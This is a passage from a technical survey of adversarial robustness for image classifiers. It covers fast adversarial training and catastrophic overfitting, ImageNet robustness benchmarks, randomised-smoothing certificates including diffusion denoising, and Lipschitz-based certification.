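Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to single-step training but started from a perturbation drawn at random from the whole allowed region. They then take one gradient-sign step of 1.25ε and clip the result to radius ε. Tramèr and colleagues had already tried a random first step in training on MNIST, but with a more restricted starting point and a smaller gradient step. Their network kept only 18% accuracy under PGD.

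The table compares the new method with free training on a ResNet-50. Training used four consumer graphics processors, and the test was a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

| Method | Radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 2/255 | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12 hours |
| Free, m = 4 | 2/255 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52 hours |
| Single step | 4/255 | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12 hours |
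| Free, m = 4 | 4/255 | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52 hours |

Robustness is nearly equal, but the single-step networks lose 3.5 to 5 points of clean accuracy. Each single-step update needs two gradient computations and each free update only one, so the time saved comes mainly from a shorter schedule. Wong and colleagues made 15 passes over the data, or 30 gradient computations per image, whereas free training used 92 per image. They also began with smaller images and used lower-precision arithmetic, which would have cut free training to 39 hours.

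### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can collapse without warning, a failure Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded this on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, without a random start. Around the 23rd epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack used in training rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tracked only accuracy under the training attack would have seen a large improvement.

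The collapse happens when the loss stops being locally linear. If the loss were exactly linear within the allowed radius, its gradient would be the same everywhere there, and one step would find the worst allowed image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure local linearity by the cosine of the angle between the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby. The cosine is 1 for a linear loss and 0 when the two gradients are at right angles. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass over the training data. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same kind of distortion on ImageNet.

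Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it showed the network a wider variety of perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every change in PGD training to the full 8/255, which removed the variety. The network kept 50.6% accuracy, compared with 50.5% under normal PGD training.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the average perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With a radius of 8/255, the random start gives perturbations about as long as a plain step of 7/255. Training with that plain step worked about as well, at 45.4% compared with 45.6% for the random start.

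*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead attributes the benefit of random starts to helping the network recover from collapse. In its experiments, single-step training without random starts also produced a robust network, as long as each collapse was followed by a few batches of PGD training. Random starts only postpone the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), random starts delayed it on CIFAR-10 from the 20th pass over the training data to the 70th.

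Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the cosine to the training loss. It prevented the collapse at every radius they tried, but training took about three times as long as with the plain single-step method. Two-step PGD slows training less, since it needs three gradient computations where the single-step method needs two. However, like the single-step method, it collapsed on CIFAR-10 at large radii.

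Collapse has been less of a problem on ImageNet at the usual radii. With Wong and colleagues' schedule, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw none at 2/255 or 4/255, even without random starts. At 6/255, training with random starts collapsed after three passes while training without them did not, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. They did not have the resources to repeat the run, so this may be chance. They also trained for only 15 passes, whereas recent networks train for up to 300.

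### What raised robustness

Attacks that needed less computation made it practical to experiment with the rest of the training procedure. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) did so in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, using two-step attacks at radius 4/255. They compared ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, with the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other.

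Both normally begin with a "patch stem", a first layer that processes separate squares of the image. Singh and colleagues replaced it with a few small, overlapping convolutions. They also started adversarial training from a network already trained without a defence, instead of from random weights, and then added heavy augmentation, which distorts, blends and partly erases the training images. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack on 5,000 images.

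| Change | ConvNeXt-T, clean | ConvNeXt-T, robust | ViT-S, clean | ViT-S, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training, patch stem | 64.0% | 37.1% | 61.5% | 31.8% |
| Convolutional stem | 64.2% | 37.6% | 62.8% | 34.4% |
| Start from an undefended network | 69.1% | 42.2% | 71.2% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 69.1% | 47.5% | 69.9% | 44.0% |
| 300 passes instead of 50 | 72.7% | 49.5% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

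Over the whole sequence of changes, clean accuracy rose by 9 points and robust accuracy by 12 for ConvNeXt-T, and by 11 and 16 points for ViT-S. The two networks benefited from different changes. Better initial weights raised ViT-S's robust accuracy by almost 10 points, while heavy augmentation did not improve it until training was lengthened. The order of the changes also matters, because training ConvNeXt-T with heavy augmentation failed when it began from random weights.

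A modern architecture alone does not seem to be enough. With basic training, ConvNeXt-T scored 37.1% under AutoAttack, close to the 36.3% that Shafahi and colleagues' two-step ResNet-50 scored under the weaker PGD test. The final recipe uses two attack steps and one weight update in each of 300 passes, or about 900 gradient computations per image, 30 times as many as Wong and colleagues' schedule.

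Larger networks are also more robust. Singh and colleagues' best small network reached 50.2% and their best large one 56.3%. In Shafahi and colleagues' free training at 4/255, accuracy under PGD rose from 31.8% for ResNet-50 to 34.3% for ResNet-101 and 36.0% for ResNet-152.

The evidence that extra training data helps is weaker on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where Gowal and colleagues gained more than seven points from 500,000 extra images. According to Bunzel, 29 of the 30 ImageNet networks on RobustBench used no additional training data, so the leaderboard provides little evidence either way. Singh and colleagues found no further benefit from starting with a network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k.

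Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a 3.2-point fall in attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4-point fall. But the attacks were visible changes, such as masks, corruptions and shifts in style, that were not bounded in any norm, so the figures don't predict L-infinity robustness. The models trained on more data also tended to be larger, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

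### Results at radius 4/255

The top ImageNet network on RobustBench has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack. It dates from 2024, and the leaderboard lists no networks from later years. In 2026, Reznik and colleagues still used networks of this generation as examples of high robustness. All four networks in the table were trained on three-step PGD at 4/255.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive |
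|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% | 59% |
| ViT-B | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% | 67% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% | 76% |
| Swin-L, a transformer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% | 78% |

Size does not explain all of these differences. The ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule than the others, and Singh and colleagues' best ConvNeXt-T roughly matched the ViT-B with a third as many parameters. The test used 1,000 images, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

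The leaderboard's top ImageNet score also needs some caution, because AutoAttack could have overestimated the network's robustness. The network is a Swin-L modified by MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals. Another MeanSparse network has the highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10, but it lost first place there after a different attack found more errors. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks to the leaderboard, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest an overestimate.

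CW results for these networks are scarce. Tramèr and colleagues included PGD with the CW loss among the 20 attacks they transferred to their ImageNet networks, but they reported only the worst result, and single-step attacks transferred best. Shafahi and colleagues attacked their networks directly using PGD with the CW loss, but only on CIFAR-10. Against 100-step PGD, one of their free-trained networks kept 46.6% accuracy with the CW loss and 46.2% with cross-entropy. None of these studies ran the full minimum-norm attack on an adversarially trained ImageNet network. The nearest substitute is AutoAttack's logit-ratio loss, a rescaled CW loss.

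### The loss of clean accuracy

Bunzel measures the cost of robustness by subtracting an undefended network's clean accuracy from the robust network's. The answer depends on which undefended network serves as the reference:

- Compared with the best undefended ImageNet network, at 91.0%, the 30 robust networks lose 17.9 points on average.
- Compared with an undefended network of the same architecture, they lose 8.5 points on average, with a median of 7.7. The results range from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4.

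The second comparison is better for judging adversarial training itself. Bunzel's chart captions give the matched loss as 8.5 to 20 points, but 8.5 is the average loss, not the smallest. The captions also give ranges of 50% to 84% for clean accuracy and 26% to 64% for robust accuracy, but his statistics imply a clean range of 52.9% to 81.5%, and the leading network's robust accuracy is 62.12%.

Even the matched comparison does not completely isolate the effect of adversarial training. Bunzel takes some reference accuracies from the original architecture papers and others from a library's older weights, rather than from newer weights trained with an improved recipe. If a robust network trained for longer and with heavier augmentation than its reference, the comparison will understate the accuracy lost to adversarial training. In a more controlled comparison by Shafahi and colleagues, training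 a ResNet-50 with two-step PGD at radius 4/255 lowered its accuracy by 11.9 points, from 76.0% to 64.1%.

The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training has shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of new robust networks rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best undefended accuracy rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%. The leading robust networks now classify unaltered images more accurately than that undefended ResNet-50 did.

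### Other norms and radii

L-infinity training gives some protection in other norms, but the amount varies widely. Singh and colleagues tested their networks at an L2 radius of 2 and an L1 radius of 75. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so the L1 limit lets an attacker change 75 pixel values from black to white. Every network in the table was trained with the full recipe, only at an L-infinity radius of 4/255.

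| Network | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S, patch stem | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |

The L2 results are much better than the geometry guarantees, since robustness at 4/255 ensures robustness only to L2 changes of up to about 0.016. One reason may be that an L2 change of 2, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, alters each value by only about 1.3/255. To leave the region covered in training, the attacker must concentrate the change in fewer pixels. An L1 attacker can concentrate it much further, and accuracy is correspondingly lower.

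L-infinity accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in the other norms. The two ConvNeXt networks differ by one point in L-infinity and by ten in each of the other norms. Heavy augmentation raised the patch-stem ConvNeXt's L-infinity accuracy by 4.9 points but lowered its L2 accuracy by 4.3. Singh and colleagues note that training against several norms at once gives worse results in each norm than training for that norm alone.

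A network's robust accuracy at one radius is a lower bound on its robust accuracy at smaller radii in the same norm, because the larger radius also allows every smaller change, but accuracy can fall at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, the network that Ding and colleagues trained at an L2 radius of 0.5 lost about half its robust accuracy when the radius doubled. The ImageNet leaderboard covers only 4/255, so it doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls beyond that. Singh and colleagues trained their networks further to improve robustness at 8/255.

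Reznik and colleagues tested robust networks on images that were not limited to small perturbations. They generated 1,008 images on which two robust networks confidently disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the networks' two answers. The four networks used to make the images matched people's choices about half the time, but the design nearly forces this result, because only one network in each pair can agree with a given choice. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks, which agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

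## Certificates from random noise

A better attack could lower every robust accuracy given so far for an adversarially trained ImageNet network. Randomised smoothing instead provides a lower bound on robust accuracy. It classifies many noisy copies of an image, returns the most common answer, and uses the size of the majority to prove how much the image can be altered without changing that answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes it as the only certified defence that had worked on full-size ImageNet images at the time.

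### The smoothed classifier

The method starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier, and builds a new one, g, the smoothed classifier:

g(x) = the class c that maximises the probability that f(x + η) = c.

Here η is random noise added to the image, drawn independently for each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

At σ = 0.25, the lowest noise level in the ImageNet experiments, the noise has a standard deviation of about 64 brightness steps and an L2 length of about 97 over a whole image. The perturbations that g provably resists at this level are over a hundred times shorter. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes drown out the small deliberate ones.

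The certificate covers only g, and f may remain easy to fool. Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to use the majority vote for real predictions too. The base classifier also has to recognise very noisy images, which ordinary networks are not trained on, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with noise of the same σ.

### The certified radius

Suppose f assigns the noisy copies of x to class A with probability p_A, and to the runner-up class with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every perturbation with an L2 length below

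R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a standard normal variable falls below 2.33 in 99% of draws, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If σ is 0.5 and f classifies 99% of the copies as "dog" and 1% as "wolf", the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst base classifier that fits these probabilities. Moving the image by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Before the move, the classifier labels 99% of the cloud "dog", but we don't know where the other 1% lies. The move does the most damage if all the "wolf" points lie in the direction of δ, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to it, because the density of the cloud rises most there. A boundary that cuts off 1% of the cloud is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 1.16. When the image has moved that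 far, the centre of the cloud is on the boundary and the two classes tie. Any other arrangement of the "wolf" points would let the image move at least as far before the classes tie. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, identifies the worst arrangement.

Salman and colleagues derived the same radius from a Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit change in its input. They showed that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed class probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance. In the example, these values for "dog" and "wolf" start 4.65 apart and approach each other by at most 2/σ = 4 per unit, so they can't meet within a distance of 1.16. A simpler bound on the probabilities themselves would certify a radius of only 0.31, because it doesn't account for how slowly a probability near 1 must start to fall.

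The formula can't be improved without more information about f, because for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with exactly these probabilities changes its answer. If f is linear with two classes, smoothing leaves its decisions unchanged and R is the exact distance to the boundary. For a neural network, the true distance may be greater than R.

### From a sample of votes to a certificate

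Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify n new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate's label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, with a probability of at most α that the bound is too high.
4. If the bound is above 0.5, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

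The last step assigns all the remaining probability to a single rival class, which reduces the formula to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues used n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, so on average at most one certificate in a thousand is false. The table shows the results for 10,000 copies, the same α and σ = 0.5.

| Copies labelled "dog" | Lower bound on p_A | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 1.60 |
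| 9,900 | 0.987 | 1.11 |
| 9,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 |
| 6,000 | 0.585 | 0.11 |
| 5,100 | 0.494 | abstains |

With 9,900 votes, the radius is 1.11 instead of 1.16 because p_A is uncertain. Ten times as many copies with the same share of votes would raise the radius to about 1.15.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius, because a sample can't prove that f never errs. If all n copies agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which is 0.9993 for 10,000 copies and limits the radius to about 3.2σ. The limit rises to 3.8σ with 100,000 copies, and reaching 4σ would take about 220,000.

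This limit reveals a slip in Cohen and colleagues' summary of their ImageNet results, which attributes the 19% certified at radius 2 to noise of σ = 0.5. At that noise level, 100,000 copies can't certify a radius above about 1.9. Salman and colleagues list the same result under σ = 1, which is consistent with the limit.

The procedure can abstain even when one class is far ahead. If "dog" has a probability of 0.45 and no other class has more than 0.05, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, but the sampling procedure abstains because "dog" has less than half the votes. This matters more on ImageNet, where the remaining votes can be spread over 999 classes.

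Predicting a class without certifying it takes far fewer noisy copies of the image, because the classifier only has to establish which class is most common. It abstains if the counts for the top two classes are too close to tell apart. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can exploit this. In the example with a radius of 1.16, a perturbation just below that length may leave "dog" with only slightly more than half the votes. The ideal smoothed classifier still returns "dog", but one that estimates the vote from a sample will often abstain. Cohen and colleagues note that a variant of the theorem could guarantee a clear lead. For example, requiring "dog" to keep at least 55% of the votes would shorten the radius from 1.16 to 1.10.

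### The first certificates on ImageNet

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced PixelDP, the method that produced the first certified ImageNet classifier. It is based on differential privacy, which adds noise to a computation on a database so that changing one record hardly changes the distribution of results. PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records, so a small change to the image can change the average class scores only slightly.

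The privacy guarantee has two parameters, a and b, usually written ε and δ. It ensures that a perturbation up to the chosen size can raise or lower any average score by at most a factor of eᵃ, plus a small allowance that depends on b. The prediction is safe if

top score > e²ᵃ · (runner-up's score) + (1 + eᵃ) · b.

This certificate is valid but loose. For average scores of 0.99 and 0.01 and pixel noise of σ = 0.5, the best choice of a and b gives a radius of about 0.28, a quarter of the 1.16 from Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

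Lecuyer and colleagues avoided retraining a large network by adding the noise inside a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. They placed the autoencoder in front of a ready-made Inception v3, which they then adjusted briefly to work with the autoencoder's output. The undefended network had 77.5% clean accuracy. A version built for perturbations of L2 length 0.1 had 68.3%, with 59% certified at a radius of 0.09. A version built for 0.3 had 57.7%, with 40% certified at 0.2.

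They also tested these networks with the CW attack, using nine values of c, 100 steps for each, and gradients averaged over 20 draws of noise. At an L2 distance of 0.5, the network built for a distance of 0.1 kept more than 60% accuracy, compared with 11% for the undefended network. Its certificates covered a slightly smaller share of images even at 0.09, so it withstood the attack at much larger distances than it could certify. This gap arose partly because the theorem is loose, and perhaps partly because the attack was too weak, with only 900 steps per image.

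Carlini and colleagues put PixelDP's certified accuracy at 16% for a radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues raised this to 49% with a ResNet-50. On the same network, their sharper theorem gave higher certified accuracy than the earlier proofs.

### Adversarial training inside a certified method

Salman and colleagues kept Cohen and colleagues' certificate and trained a better base classifier for it. Their method, SmoothAdv, is adversarial training with attacks on the smoothed classifier.

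Attacking a vote takes some care, because the vote changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. SmoothAdv replaces each copy's vote with the probabilities that the network assigns to that copy. If F(x)ₜ is the probability of the correct class t, the attack looks for an image x′ within the radius that maximises

−log( average of F(x′ + η)ₜ over the noise η ).

An easy mistake is to average the logarithms instead. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 on two noisy copies, and another leaves it with 0.4 on both. The average probabilities are 0.45 and 0.40, so the second perturbation does more damage to the smoothed classifier. But the average of −log F is 3.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so maximising that quantity would favour the first. The average can be raised mostly by making the network extremely wrong on a few copies. Cohen and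 colleagues had tried an attack of this kind and found it ineffective.

One training update works as follows:

1. Draw m noise patterns for each image.
2. Add all m patterns to the current version of the image and average the probability of the correct class.
3. Take a step of PGD or DDN to reduce that average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same noise patterns.
5. Train the network on the final image with each of the m patterns added.

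The attack needs many noise patterns when used as a test. On CIFAR-10, with one pattern it did less damage than an ordinary PGD attack on the base classifier, and it kept improving up to about 128 patterns. Using that many in training would take too much compute. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues trained with a single pattern and only one or two attack steps, and this still took up to six days on four V100 processors.

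With a single noise pattern there is nothing to average, so the right and wrong objectives are identical. The method then differs from ordinary adversarial training only in that the attack includes the noise that the network will train on. Even this reduced version raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that more patterns would have helped further.

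On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv's networks were more robust than Cohen and colleagues', as well as easier to certify. SmoothAdv's certified accuracy, a lower bound on its robust accuracy, was higher than the accuracy that Cohen and colleagues' networks kept under attack, which is an upper bound on theirs. The SmoothAdv networks also voted more consistently. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that did best at a radius of 1, certification abstained on 5.8% of images for SmoothAdv and 29.5% for Cohen and colleagues.

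Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave lower certified accuracy at every radius, with or without noise added after the attack. A network that resists attacks on clean images doesn't necessarily classify noisy ones consistently.

### Removing the noise before classifying

Another approach denoises the noisy copies before passing them to an ordinary classifier. Salman, Sun and others introduced this "denoised smoothing" in 2020 with denoisers trained for the purpose, and certified 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues reached 71.1% by using a diffusion model as the denoiser. The denoiser and classifier together form the base classifier f, so the same certificate applies.

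A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to undo noise. During training, it receives images of the form

√α · x + √(1 − α) · (standard normal noise),

where α runs from 1 for a clean image to 0 for pure noise. From such an image and its noise level, the model learns to estimate the clean original x. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so the two forms have to be matched:

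1. Add noise of standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the α for which (1 − α)/α = σ², and multiply the noisy image by √α.
3. Run the diffusion model once and take its estimate of the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate.

The diffusion model uses pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1, which doubles the noise level. Noise of 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1, so α is 0.5.

A diffusion model generates a new picture by repeating a denoising step hundreds of times, adding a little fresh noise after each estimate. Carlini and colleagues stop after the first estimate, which is blurry but mostly faithful to the original image. The full process produces sharp details that may belong to a different object. In their examples, the classifier recognised the blurry versions more often. A single step also takes far less computation, which matters because each certificate needs thousands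 of noisy copies of the image.

But repeated steps can also improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a sampler that ran the diffusion model 35 times per image without adding fresh noise raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 64% to 73% at σ = 0.5.

Training a diffusion model on many noise levels helps at each one. Carlini and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 diffusion model only at σ = 0.5 and another on the full range of noise levels. At σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of images denoised by the specialised model and 72.3% of those denoised by the general one.

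### What the ImageNet results measure

The table gives the best certified accuracy of each method at three L2 radii, with the clean accuracy of the same classifier in brackets.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 16% (33%) | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| SmoothAdv | 56% (65%) | 43% (54%) | 20% (40%) |
| Diffusion denoising | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

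No single classifier achieves a whole row from the second row down, because each radius favours a different noise level. The diffusion results show the trade-off:

| Noise σ | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

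The zeros appear because 10,000 copies can't certify a radius larger than 3.2σ. They don't mean that attacks succeed at those radii. A user who wants the 54.3% at radius 1 has to accept 67.8% at radius 0.5 instead of 71.1%.

Part of the diffusion method's lead comes from a stronger classifier. Carlini and colleagues used BEiT, a large transformer with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, while Cohen and colleagues and Salman and colleagues used a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues replaced a classifier pretrained on extra data with a smaller one trained only on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 fell from 63.0% to 55.7%, slightly below the 57.6% of SmoothAdv without extra data. Fine-tuning this classifier on denoised images raised it to 63.8%. The diffusion method can therefore do well without extra data, but it then needs some training.

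At radius 3, the diffusion method falls behind SmoothAdv. Carlini and colleagues suggest that when the noise is very strong, the denoiser adds content that was not in the original image, which leads to votes for a wrong class. The number of copies probably matters too. With 10,000 copies at σ = 1, an image can be certified at radius 3 only if at most three copies are classified differently. With the 100,000 copies that the two earlier methods used, the limit is about 100, a share more than three times as large. A larger sample might therefore raise the 13.1% without any change to the networks.

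Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, use abstention to reduce the trade-off between noise levels. Their classifier starts at the highest level and accepts a label only if it assigns that label to enough noisy copies of the image. Otherwise it abstains at that level and moves to a lower one, where the image is easier to recognise. A single diffusion model denoises the copies at every level.

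The certificate for this cascade has to rule out a different answer at every level tried. Suppose that at σ = 1 only 40% of the copies are "dog" and 20% are "wolf", so the classifier moves to σ = 0.25, where 98% are "dog". The lower level certifies a radius of 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.98), or 0.51. At the higher level, "wolf" can't reach half the votes within a radius of 1 × Φ⁻¹(0.8), or 0.84. The cascade's radius is the smaller of the two, 0.51. In one of Jeong and Shin's experiments, the cascade and a fine-tuned diffusion model together raised clean accuracy from 30.6% to 72.5%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 2 from 12.6% to 14.1%. Confident errors at a high noise level remain a problem, because the classifier accepts them without trying the lower levels.

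### Why L-infinity radii are small

A certificate from Gaussian noise covers an L2 ball. For a 224 by 224 image, the L-infinity radius it guarantees is the L2 radius divided by about 388. Salman and colleagues certified 38.2% of ImageNet images at an L-infinity radius of 1/255, which requires an L2 radius of about 1.5, compared with 28.6% for Cohen and colleagues' networks.

Covering the usual L∞ test radius of 4/255 would require a certified L2 radius of about 6.1. Even if the classifier gave all 10,000 noisy copies of an image the same label, the noise level σ would have to be at least 1.9, almost twice the full range from black to white. The clean accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' model had already fallen to 60% at σ = 1.

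A better conversion wouldn't improve the L-infinity certificate, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same under any perturbation longer than R, even one that changes every pixel value by the same small amount. Improving the certificate would require a different kind of noise or information about the network beyond its votes.

Higher resolution doesn't solve the problem either. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognisable under more noise. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224 by 224 image gives a 56 by 56 image with a quarter of the noise, so σ and the certified L2 radius can both be about four times as large for the larger image. But that image also has 16 times as many pixel values, so converting its L2 radius to an L-infinity radius means dividing by a number four times as large, and the L-infinity radius stays about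 the same.

### The cost of a certificate

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that smoothing needs a lot of computation and gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Networks with a known Lipschitz constant, by contrast, give a certificate from a single forward pass.

PixelDP typically needed about 300 noisy passes to certify a prediction. Cohen and colleagues used 100,100 passes, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics processor. Certifying all 50,000 images in ImageNet's usual test set would take about 64 days at that rate, which helps explain why they tested only 500. Predicting without a certificate took 100 passes and 0.15 seconds.

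Diffusion denoising uses fewer copies but larger networks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *DiffSmooth* that denoising 10,000 copies of one ImageNet image took 553 seconds and classifying them with a ResNet-50 took 11 seconds. At that speed, the full test set would take almost 11 months.

Since classification is much faster than denoising, DiffSmooth denoises each copy once and then classifies several slightly noisy versions of the result. Its headline ImageNet results are certified accuracies of 48.2% at a radius of 1 and 53.0% at 1.5. These can't both be the best figures for their radii, because every image certified at 1.5 is also certified at 1.

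Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that give each image only as many copies as it needs, and others that use tighter confidence intervals. The paper's own method runs the clean image through the network once, without any noisy copies. It uses the network's local slope to estimate how noise would spread the logits, and converts that estimate into a distribution over class probabilities. It then samples from this distribution, which takes very little computation. Lin and colleagues report certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and up to 494 times as fast on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi 4. They also report higher certified accuracy, without training on noise.

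The higher accuracy should be treated with caution because the confidence bound covers less than it does in standard smoothing. The standard bound accounts for the whole difference between the sample and the true vote, but the bound in Lin and colleagues' method accounts only for sampling from the estimated distribution, which may itself be wrong. The estimate assumes that the network is roughly linear over the range of the noise. Lin and colleagues justify this assumption for small noise, but even σ = 0.25 moves an ImageNet image by an L2 distance of about 97. An ordinary network often misclassifies such noisy images, which is why standard smoothing certifies so little without noise training. The guarantee depends on Lin and colleagues' theoretical argument that their certificates are valid, as well as on the sampling. Classifying real noisy copies of the certified images would directly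 test whether the votes match the estimate.

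## Certificates from bounds on the network

A certificate can come from bounds on the network instead of noisy copies of the image. Lipschitz networks limit how much the logits can change per unit of L2 distance, and interval bounds give the range of values each layer could produce under an L-infinity perturbation.

### From a margin to a radius

Suppose the margin changes by at most K per unit of L2 distance. A perturbation δ can then lower it by at most K · ‖δ‖₂, so

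margin(x + δ) ≥ margin(x) − K · ‖δ‖₂.

The prediction can't change while the right-hand side is positive, which gives a certified radius of margin(x)/K. In the linear example, the margin is 1 and K is 5, so the radius is 0.2. The CW attack finds an error at exactly that distance, so no larger certificate is possible.

With several classes, K is not the same as the Lipschitz constant L of the whole list of logits. If the image moves by ‖δ‖₂, the list moves by at most L · ‖δ‖₂. The attacker reduces the margin most by lowering the correct logit and raising one rival by the same amount. A movement of length 1 split this way changes each logit by 1/√2, so the gap between them shrinks by √2. The radius is therefore margin(x)/(√2 · L). Lai and colleagues and Brau and colleagues both use this formula. For the dog photograph with a margin of 1.7 and a network with L = 1, the radius is 1.20. Dividing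 by L alone would give 1.7, which isn't a valid certificate.

A separate constant for each pair of classes can give a larger radius. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, compute it as

Kₜₖ = ‖wₜ − wₖ‖₂ · (constant of all earlier layers),

where wₜ and wₖ are the last layer's weights for the correct class t and a wrong class k. The radius is the smallest value of (Z(x)ₜ − Z(x)ₖ)/Kₜₖ over all wrong classes, and the runner-up doesn't always set it. If "wolf" is 1.7 below "dog" with a constant of 0.5, and "car" is 5.0 below with a constant of 2, the two limits are 3.4 and 2.5. "Car" then determines the radius.

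Rescaling the logits can't inflate these certificates. Multiplying every logit by 100, roughly what defensive distillation did, multiplies the margin and the constant alike.

### Why depth loosens the bound

Computing a deep network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so researchers multiply the constants of its layers to get an upper bound. The bound is exact only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layers have stretched most.

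Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two values by 3 and divides the second by 3, and the next layer does the opposite. Together the two layers leave the values unchanged, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 9. For ten such pairs, the product is about 3.5 billion. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the computed bounds for standard pretrained networks vacuous.

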